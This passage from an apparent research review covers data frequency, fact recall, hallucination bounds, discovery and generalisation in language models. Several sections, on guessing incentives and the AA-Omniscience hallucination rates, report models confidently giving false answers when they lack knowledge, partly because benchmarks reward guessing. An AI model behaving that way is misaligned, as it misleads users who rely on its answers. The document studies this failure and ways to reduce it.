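so doubling the number of documents adds about 3 points.

This makes it hard to improve accuracy on rare subjects by adding text. If a fact has 10 relevant documents, the first 10-point gain takes 90 more, the second another 900 and the third another 9,000. Making the whole corpus five times larger, with the same mix of text, would add only about 7 points. Collecting text from other places may not help much either, because facts that are rare in one corpus are mostly rare in the others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the questions by number of relevant documents in each of the five collections, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. The formula only roughly describes averages over many questions. It doesn't give the chance that a model learns any particular fact, and the line has to flatten before accuracy reaches 100%.

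A similar pattern exists in models that connect images with text. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "abbey", appeared in five collections of captioned images. They then tested 34 models that recognise or generate images. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency raised performance by about the same amount. The pattern remained when they trained a model without the 50 million images most similar to the test images, so near-copies of them cannot fully explain it. The result suggests that diminishing returns are not specific to text, although the models tested were not language models, and recognising an object is quite different from recalling a fact.

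### Testing whether frequency causes the difference

Correlation alone does not show that more documents make a model more accurate, because questions about obscure subjects might simply be harder. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered a set of questions typed into Google when they could read the relevant Wikipedia page. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. This makes it less likely that the questions were simply harder, though the test measured reading comprehension rather than memory.

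Retraining a model without the relevant documents is a better test. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large web corpus. They then picked 100 quiz questions from each frequency group, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so accuracy could not fall much.

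This is good evidence that the documents matter, but it doesn't confirm the 10-point slope. The experiment compared all of the relevant documents with none, and didn't test a reduction from 10,000 to 1,000. The deleted documents also contained a lot of other information about the same subjects.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made much smaller changes. They started from intermediate versions of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, and repeated short stretches of its training with some documents replaced. They tested facts that the model had first learned during those stretches, for example that Paris is the capital of France. When they replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer (0.5–4.7% of the total), accuracy on these facts fell but was still 31 to 67 points higher than if the model had always given the most common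 answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned the subject or the answer (17–44% of the total), the model did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. Moving documents that mentioned both into an earlier stretch made the model learn the facts sooner.

The model may have kept some information about Paris and France from the earlier part of training, which the researchers left unchanged. It may also have combined information from documents that mention only one of the two. In either case, counting the documents that mention both misses some of the data the model learned the fact from.

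A model can also learn to use frequency as a shortcut. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo 2's corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, although Brazil has about 15 times the area. Early in training, small models tended to choose the country they had seen more often. Later, they tended to choose whichever country the question mentioned first or last. They learned to compare the areas only if the training data included enough examples of the task.

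The researchers then selected text in which each country appeared about equally often. This made the early preference for common names much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Selecting text this way tests frequency more directly than deleting documents does, but it also changed the topics in the training data.

The same phases appeared in OLMo 2, whose training data the researchers didn't alter. They tested its 32-billion-parameter version on 18 kinds of comparison after it had trained on 9 billion tokens. In 15 of them, frequency predicted its choices better than position or the true values did. These included 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller item, where picking the more common name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the right answers can't explain the preference for common names.

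### Larger models and retrieval

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare subjects. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its number of parameters. Extending that trend suggests that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. But all the BLOOM models learned from the same corpus, so this estimate, which now looks far too pessimistic, doesn't account for the effects of better data or longer training.

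As an alternative, they tested retrieval, which means searching for relevant text and giving it to the model along with the question. They first gave the GPT-Neo family of models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. Accuracy rose greatly, and the models now did better on rare subjects than on common ones, as people had.

In practice, a system has to find the right paragraph itself. The researchers used BM25, a standard search method based on the words a passage shares with the question, and gave the models its top three paragraphs. This improved accuracy at every level of frequency, especially for rare facts. The search was slightly less reliable for rare subjects, so accuracy still depended somewhat on frequency. Retrieval works well for simple factual questions as long as the answer is written somewhere the system can search.

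### Better ways of counting

Counting mentions of a subject by searching for its exact name can give badly wrong results. A Wikipedia article about the American football player Josh Allen calls his team "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", and it also mentions the city of Buffalo. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used software to label mentions in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones, by what they refer to. As they retrieved more passages about each subject, the share that actually mentioned it fell as low as 27% with exact-name searches but stayed above 97% with the labels.

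Even with these more careful counts, accuracy depended heavily on frequency. Small models trained on the labelled text got 66% of questions right when the subject and the answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions. Pythia-1.4B, which was trained on far more text, scored 67% and 8.7%. So for facts that the smaller corpus covered well, training on it worked about as well as training on a much larger general corpus. The small models also learned facts better when the text named the subject explicitly.

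*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Pythia-12B rose with the frequency of the name used in the question, and also with the total frequency of the subject under all its names. The correlation with total frequency was stronger, which suggests that the model can use at least some of what it learned under one name to answer a question that uses another.

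The word-frequency score that Kim and colleagues used to select documents does not account for a document's subject. The one-bit drop that raised accuracy by about 14 points means that the benchmark's words became, on average, about twice as common in the training text. The BLOOM results suggest that doubling the number of documents raises accuracy by only 3 points. The tests differ, but the larger gain probably also means that the selected documents resembled the benchmarks in more than vocabulary.

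The slope was only about 8 points per bit when the researchers selected from another corpus. Copied test questions explain little of the benefit, since removing documents that shared thirteen-word sequences with the benchmarks reduced the gain only from 4.1 to 3.4 points in one comparison. However, the score did not predict which corpus would be best for tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English, so word frequencies can't be used to measure data coverage in general.

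### Rare facts in current models

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counts as encoded if the model usually produces it when given the part of the Wikipedia article that leads up to it. It counts as known only if the model can answer four questions about it without that text. For the Oasis fact, two questions ask where the band played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

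GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26–34% of them. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where frequency still matters:

| Wikipedia pages the facts came from | Facts encoded | Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | Encoded facts recalled with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
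| Least visited fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

Reasoning helps with a question like where a band first played, even though there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues think it mainly helps the model find facts it has already stored. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, compared with 5–20% of those that were not encoded.

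These results are the main reason to doubt the estimate of 10^18 parameters. For facts like these, improving recall now seems more useful than adding documents. But page visits only roughly indicate how often the training data mention a subject, and developers probably give Wikipedia more weight than most websites. A fact from a little-read Wikipedia article may still be much easier to learn than one that appears only on a local newspaper's website, so the finding that nearly everything is encoded may not apply to facts found only on such sites.

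### When the model has the facts and still gets the answer wrong

A model can also recall a fact it has learned but fail to use it when answering a question. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and also asked for the length of each river. The models would have been right more often if their comparisons had matched the numbers they gave.

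When models compared two rivers, they were influenced by which was more famous and, even more, by which the question mentioned first. In a sample that balanced these cues, models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was the more famous one. The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own numerical estimates when those estimates were accurate. Writing out the reasoning made models of all sizes use their estimates more.

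Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied harder questions in *KnowledgeBerg* that require a complete list of facts. One example requires knowing all 88 constellations, sorting them into groups and comparing the sizes of the groups. They wrote 4,800 multiple-choice questions of this kind and separately asked models to write out the lists. There was almost no correlation between the completeness and accuracy of a model's list and whether it answered the matching question correctly (0.002, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Qwen3.5-27B answered 44.2% of the questions correctly, the most of the 11 open models, but its lists scored only 12.2 out of 100.

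The researchers then gave the models the complete list, asked them to reason step by step, or did both. The average accuracies were:

| | Default prompt | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 31.9% | 34.1% |
| With the list | 33.9% | 46.8% |

The list added only 2 points on its own, so having the facts was not enough. It added almost 13 points when the models also reasoned step by step, so missing facts were holding them back too. The near-zero correlation therefore makes data coverage look less important than it is. Retrieval added at most 3.8 points here, probably because finding a few relevant passages helps less when a question needs a whole list and several steps of reasoning.

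A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 65.2% right with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers read 100 of its wrong answers and attributed 42 to missing facts, 38 to applying facts incorrectly, and 17 to failing to identify which facts the question required. The other three resulted from flaws in the test.

### Methods learned from other documents

Counting exact terms is most misleading for questions that call for a method, because a model can learn the method from documents that use completely different numbers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers, using influence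 functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a document had more or less weight in training.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They almost never contained the answers to the mathematical questions, even when those answers were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced a model's answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Some of the most influential documents explained how to calculate a slope or contained code that did it.

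The evidence covers only a few easy tasks, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7, and the researchers chose tasks that the models could already do. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the pretraining data, and influence functions are approximations. Still, the shared influence between questions would be hard to explain if the models were just looking up memorised answers.

This is consistent with the earlier results on multiplication. A model could learn a general method and still carry it out less reliably with less familiar numbers, especially if it has to answer at once, as GPT-J did, while Ruis and colleagues' models wrote out their steps. Counting the documents that link Dante to Florence makes sense for a question about his birthplace. For a question about the slope of a line, the relevant count is closer to the number of documents that show how to calculate a slope, and a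 search for the numbers in the question would miss most of them.

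## What models do with facts seen once or never

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from a rule, from arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only from a document that states them. A model that has learned how to calculate slopes can find the slope of a line it has never seen, but it can't calculate an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday.

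Models make mistakes both on arbitrary facts and on questions they could answer by reasoning, but for different reasons. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so V3's mistake doesn't seem to come from missing information. But reasoning can't produce an arbitrary fact such as Kalai's birthday, so the first thing that matters there is whether the corpus contains it.

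### Estimating how much is missing

We can estimate how often new documents will state unfamiliar facts without knowing what those facts are. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents that each state one fact, and 2,000 of them state a fact that no other document states. If we remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact is missing from the other 9,999. A new document from the same source is like the removed one, except that we compare it with 10,000 documents instead of 9,999, so there is also about a 20% chance that its fact is missing from the corpus.

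I. J. Good published the Good-Turing estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Kalai and Vempala's version for facts in a corpus is the monofact rate, the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by the number of documents. Dividing by documents rather than by distinct facts can give a much lower rate. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 documents each contain a fact that occurs only once, and the other 8,000 repeat 1,000 facts eight times each. Two thirds of the distinct facts occur only once, but the monofact rate is 20%.

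A larger corpus doesn't necessarily have a lower monofact rate. Many collections follow a power law, in which a few items are very common and most are rare, and the share of items that appear only once often stays about the same as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which can turn a repeated fact into one seen once.

### A lower bound on false statements

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala prove a minimum rate of hallucination for a model that writes freely, without a prompt. With probability at least 1 − d,

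share of false statements ≥ monofact rate − calibration error − 3e^(−s)/d − √(6 ln(6/d)/n)

Here n is the number of training documents, and s is set so that there are at least e^s plausible false statements for every true one. In the example, 95% confidence means d = 0.05, so the last term is √(6 ln 120 / 10,000), or about 5.4%. If there are a million false statements for every true one, the third term is 0.006%. The floor is then about 15% before subtracting the calibration error.

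The proof assumes that documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, that each states at most one fact, and that all of those facts are true. Real corpora violate these assumptions, but their errors would, if anything, lead to more false statements. The bound depends much more on the regularity assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. This formalizes the idea that the facts are arbitrary. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can predict next Tuesday's lunch from earlier ones, and the bound no longer holds in this form. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker bounds for cases where some unseen statements are moderately more likely to be true than others.

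A weather forecaster is usually called calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Calibration has a different meaning here. A language model is calibrated if, for every group of statements that it would produce with about the same probability, that probability matches how often real documents make those statements on average. A model that produced every plausible statement equally often would be perfectly calibrated, but it could still be wrong nearly all the time.

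The bound follows fairly directly from this definition. In the example, about 20% of new documents state a fact that the corpus lacks, so a calibrated model has to give unseen statements about 20% of its probability in total. Nothing in the data separates the few true statements from the many false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. A model that only recited its training documents would avoid these false statements, but it would give zero probability to the facts in 20% of new documents. Its calibration error would then be about 20%, and the bound would fall to about zero.

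Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because poor calibration raises the loss. Suppose a model gives a group of statements 90% of its probability, but they make up only 80% of real text. Its loss on the choice between this group and everything else is 0.545, and lowering the 90% to 80% reduces the loss to 0.500. Kalai and colleagues prove that their measure of calibration error equals the slope of the loss under this kind of rescaling, so it should be close to zero once training has settled. They also reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. However, calibration on multiple-choice answers differs slightly from the calibration in the bound.

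In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the monofact rate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once, affects hallucination. They used very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records at a time, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As they raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100%, the share of false records generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. With perfect calibration, the theoretical minimum would have been close to 100% at the highest monofact rate, but calibration error rose too, which lowered that minimum.

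They then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples without changing the original monofact rate. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This is decent evidence that calibration matters as well as rarity, although the language models learned the facts by fine-tuning on short biographies rather than in pretraining.

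### Why the floor is not an error rate on questions

A floor of 15% applies to the errors in what the model writes when nobody chooses the topic, so its error rate on users' questions can be higher or lower. The model will almost never be wrong if people only ask about Einstein's birthday, which many documents state. If they only ask about people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus, almost every date it gives will be wrong.

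Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They treat the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it enough probability, and test it on half true statements and half random false ones. The rate at which the model generates false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus a calibration term. If a fifth of the true statements concern unseen arbitrary facts, the classifier can do no better than reject them along with the false ones. It then gets 10% of the test wrong, so the model's rate of false statements is at least about 20%, minus the calibration term.

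For birthdays, each of which has 364 wrong dates, the extended bound is

share of false answers ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration error

where N is the number of training examples and the singleton rate is the share of them whose question gets an answer only once. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the floor is about 18% before calibration error. With 10,000 examples the third term alone is 90%, so there is no floor at all. The extended bound also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in training. A test made up entirely of obscure questions could therefore have a much higher error rate than the bound suggests.

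The bound also doesn't explain every hallucination. Models are known for inventing academic references, but Kalai and Vempala point out that most real papers appear in several places, such as publication indexes and their authors' web pages. There is no statistical reason a model must get such facts wrong. The errors could come from limited model capacity or from failures to recall stored facts, which Calderon and colleagues found in models.

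### Why models still guess after further training

Training after pretraining can break calibration and so remove the floor on the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions from a fixed list or with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, so hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished product.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing partly because of how researchers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's review, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one might give partial credit. Developers train and select models to do well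 on such tests, so they have a reason to let them guess.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should decline. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. They want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the other benchmarks.

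This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test it by changing the grading and measuring the result. But there is evidence that some guessing is a default that instructions can change. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score it requires, and whether a 70% average is enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material left out, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%.

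Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part that it didn't cover. The rates fell to zero and 6%, but Llama now failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover. When a stronger model graded the same responses, the drops were still large, from 85% to 2% for Claude and from 93% to 9% for Llama. In this grading, 17–19% of the answers to covered parts also contained unsupported additions. These typically overstated the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no".

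The test was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, and it counted an unsupported claim as a failure even if it was true. It was also easier in one respect than answering from memory, because the models could check the material they were given. DeepSeek-V3 had no such material, and it invented birthdays for Kalai despite a similar instruction. An instruction not to guess probably works much better when the model can check what its information covers.

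### Guessing rates in current models

The company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that guesses whenever it lacks the answer would score close to 100%.

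The table combines that page's standings in early December 2026 with two earlier reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) from October and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) from November. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | about 57% |
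| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of about 57% is calculated from its other scores. It answered 79% of questions correctly, the most of any model, and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. A model with 40% accuracy and a hallucination rate of only 20% would also be wrong on 12% of all questions. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, so it doesn't show how often a user will see a false answer.

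A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since the very small model LFM3-1.7B scored 8%. Models that know a lot can also have low rates, as Gemini 4 Carbon did when it came out in October with the best overall AA-Omniscience result. Rates can also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. When the test began in November 2025, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reported rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4 in *AA-Omniscience*. Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the questions, so comparisons over time are rough.

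At least one prominent leaderboard now rewards models for not guessing. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Under these weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and declines the rest would raise its expected score by answering one more question only if it had more than about a 56% chance of being right. The weighting works much like a confidence target, although the instructions don't have to state one.

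### From false statements to discoveries

Some unseen statements are true, and in science a true statement that nobody has made before is a discovery. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model would almost never generate one. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and false ones outnumber true ones by a million to one, a model can on average put at most about a millionth of its probability on unseen truths.

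In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) replace the regularity assumption with one that suits science better, because known chemistry makes some untested formulas far more plausible than others. They set apart a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. All other unseen statements remain arbitrary, and nearly all are false.

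If a model's frontier statements are true with average probability γ, it should make γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false claim on the frontier. That is one discovery per false claim when γ is 50%, and one for every nine when γ is 10%. Since γ must lie between α and β, the ratio lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). This follows almost directly from the definition of the frontier. Choosing likelier candidates improves the ratio but makes the discoveries less surprising. The model also makes false claims outside the frontier, which the ratio doesn't count.

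The monofact rate M then limits how much of the model's output can consist of discoveries. With calibration error C, and with ρ as the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, the expected share of discoveries is

at most β × (M + C + √(3 ln(3/d)/n))

at least α(1 − ρ) × (M − C − 3e^(−s)/d − √(6 ln(6/d)/n))

For the same 10,000-document corpus, with no calibration error, α = 20%, β = 50% and ρ = 50%, discoveries would make up between 1.5% and 11.8% of the model's statements. Doubling the monofact rate to 40% raises the range to between 3.5% and 21.8%. At the original monofact rate, a calibration error of 10% widens the range to between 0.5% and 16.8%, so poor calibration weakens the guarantee but doesn't necessarily reduce discoveries. In practice, α and β are very hard to estimate, so the formulas are more useful for predicting whether the share of discoveries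 will rise or fall than for predicting its size.

### Testing discovery in materials science and genomics

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested that direction by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on sets with monofact rates from 0% to 100%. In the materials task, a model had to give an exact chemical formula from a list of elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the genomics task, the model received a 200-base stretch of DNA and had to give the single edit that would produce specified changes in gene-regulating activity in three cell types.

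Neither task defines a "monofact" quite as the theory does. In the materials task, it was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred once in training, even though one combination can form many materials. In the genomics task, it was a DNA sequence that shared no more than 150 bases with any other training example.

The models first trained on 10,000 examples for materials or 20,000 for genomics, and then on 4,000 more that came with written reasoning from Claude Opus 5. Discoveries rose with the monofact rate in both fields, for both models and after both stages of training. This held for single answers and for sixteen attempts (pass@16). These are the pass@16 results for gpt-oss-20b on materials:

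| Monofact rate | With the crystal structure | Without the crystal structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The gain was about 6.5 points with or without the crystal structure, so clues in the structure don't explain it. Most of the improvement came in the upper half of the range. More reasoning effort raised the number of discoveries at every monofact rate but didn't remove the trend.

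The effect is real but modest, and the model made many discoveries even when the injected data contained no monofacts. This is not surprising, because the researchers changed the monofact rate only in the injected data, and both models had already learned a good deal of chemistry in pretraining. The test also measured answers to specific questions, whereas the theorems concern free generation.

The later formulas also fall outside the theory because they came from a noticeably different distribution. When the model was tested on them, 98–99% of its answers were formulas absent from the training set, whatever the monofact rate, but a higher rate made more of these answers correct. Materials held out from the 2024 copy provided a closer test of the theory. In that test, a higher monofact rate led to both more discoveries and more false answers, as the theory predicts. Both tests counted any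 formula other than the recorded one as false, even if it would have met the requirements.

Some of the "discoveries" may not have been new to the models, because a formula can appear in a paper long before it enters a database. Both models had training cutoffs in mid-2024, and before fine-tuning both assigned higher surprisal to the test materials than to the training materials. This makes simple recall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

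Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether discoveries rose only because sets with more monofacts are more diverse. They used sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements, and discoveries still rose as the monofact rate went from 0% to 40%. But at 0% every combination had two examples, while at 40% there were 4,000 combinations with one example and 1,000 with six. Some of the gain could come from the combinations with six examples rather than those with one.

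Rare examples from one field alone did little to help models make discoveries in another. Models trained only on genomics made far fewer materials discoveries, and the genomics monofact rate did not affect how many they made. When the researchers added materials examples to the genomics training data, materials discoveries generally increased with the genomics monofact rate, though not steadily.

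When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage materials data three or five times instead of once, its calibration error grew with the monofact rate, but discoveries no longer did. Repetition helped when there were few monofacts and hurt when there were many. Miao and Kearns had found that repeating a small part of the data reduces false statements, so whether to repeat data may depend on what the model is for. Repetition looks useful for birthdays, where an unseen answer is almost certainly wrong. For materials, a laboratory can test the candidates, so it may be worth accepting more false ones to get more discoveries.

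## Which kinds of novelty make models fail

Uzunoglu and colleagues could not be sure that their test formulas were new to the models. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial data. They then know every training example, so they can measure how far each test question is from the nearest one. They can also make a test unfamiliar in only one respect.

However, the results may not carry over to large language models, which have far more parameters and have trained on text about almost everything. An experiment of this kind can show that a type of novelty can cause failure, but not how often it does so in a commercial model.

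### New behaviour and new structure

Voigt and colleagues built an unusually precise test of this kind. Each problem gives the model 1,000 numerical input-output pairs from a hidden program, and the model has to write a program that produces the same outputs. The programs take one number, x, and apply up to six operations chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The language has no constants, but a program can make some, since x − x is 0 and exp(x − x) is 1. The researchers generated every valid program of this size, about 7 million.

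They measured the distance between programs in two ways. To compare behaviour, they ran each program on the same grid of inputs, rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve counted, and compressed the curve into 32 numbers. To compare structure, they split each program's syntax tree (a diagram of which operation applies to what) into small pieces and compressed the counts of those pieces into 32 numbers. Two programs can be close by one measure but not by the other. For example, x + x and x − ((x − x) − x) always give the same output but have different structures, while sin(x) and exp(x) differ by a single operation but have very different curves.

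To test support shift, the researchers found the centre of all the programs on one of these measures and drew a boundary around the 80% nearest to it. They trained a model on programs inside the boundary, then tested it on other programs inside the boundary and on programs outside it.

| What was unfamiliar outside the boundary | Measure | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | pass@1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
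| Behaviour | pass@10 | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Structure | pass@1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Structure | pass@10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |

Unfamiliar behaviour did not lower accuracy. A curve unlike any in training can still come from a program with an ordinary structure, and the model could write such programs. Unfamiliar structure lowered pass@1 by 5.8 points, about 30% of the original accuracy. Ten attempts raised accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar structures, but the gap grew to 11 points, so extra attempts did not make up for the structures missing from training.

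The outer structures might be harder even when familiar, which could explain some of the drop. The researchers didn't test this by training a model on them. Program length probably isn't the explanation, since the models solved a similar share of short and long programs.

In a stricter version, Voigt and colleagues kept only the shortest program for each behaviour. Unfamiliar structure then cut pass@1 by about 56%, but it was only 0.4% to begin with. They attribute the very low scores to the loss of alternative programs that compute the same thing. But they also cut the training set from a million programs to 100,000, which could partly explain the low scores.

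### A change of frequencies can cost more than leaving the support

The same researchers tested density shift with three training sets of a million programs each. They spread one set evenly across behaviours and another evenly across structures. For the third, which they call "diverse", they sampled evenly from groups of programs that compute the same function. These are the pass@1 results:

| Training set | Behaviour test | Structure test | Diverse test |
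|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across behaviours | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Spread across structures | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Diverse | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

The model that specialised in behaviours had the best single score, but its accuracy fell to about 10% on the other two tests, a much larger loss than the 5.8 points for structures outside the support. Density shift is milder in theory because the in-distribution error still limits the test error. However, that limit can be so loose that a change in frequencies reduces accuracy more than a small shift outside the support does.

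The diverse model stayed near 19% on every test. The researchers credit the variety of its training data, but the programs in that data also cluster around the most common behaviours and structures, while the other two sets were built to include more isolated programs. Dense coverage of common programs may therefore explain part of the model's stability.

Voigt and colleagues also measured how far each test program was from its nearest neighbour in the training set. On the diverse test, programs the models solved were no closer to the training data than those they failed on. Under a density shift, the solved programs were closer on average. The researchers conclude that the models work by fuzzy retrieval, adapting programs they know instead of building new ones from basic operations. Nearly all the wrong answers were valid programs and many came close to the target curve, which is consistent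 with this explanation. But nearby programs may be easier for other reasons, and pure retrieval would not obviously explain why unfamiliar behaviour did not reduce performance.

Larger models did better on every test, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power used in training by the same factor. The gap for unfamiliar structures widened in percentage points as the models grew. The largest model had only eight layers, and none of the models wrote out any reasoning before the program, so the results leave open whether a much larger model, or one that worked step by step, would close the gap.

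### New combinations of familiar steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested models that do write out their steps. Their artificial task, DataAlchemy, gives the model a string of letters and a list of operations. A "swap" replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and a "shift" moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL with a swap and then a shift, the model should write the intermediate result, NCCY, and then the answer, CCYN. The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two existing models on the task.

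The table gives the share of responses in which both the steps and the answer were exactly right. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

| Test | Trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination of operations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
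| Strings of three or five letters, after training on four | 0% | – | – |
| Three operations, after training on two | – | 0% | 0.3% |
| Prompt with 5% noise | – | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Prompt with 30% noise | – | 1.1% | 0.2% |

When the models made these mistakes, they repeated patterns from their training. One model, trained only on a swap followed by a shift, was asked to swap the letters of HUSP twice, which should give HUSP again. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first swap, but then shifted the letters and answered HFCU. Another model, trained only on four-letter strings, gave a four-letter answer to a question about a five-letter string.

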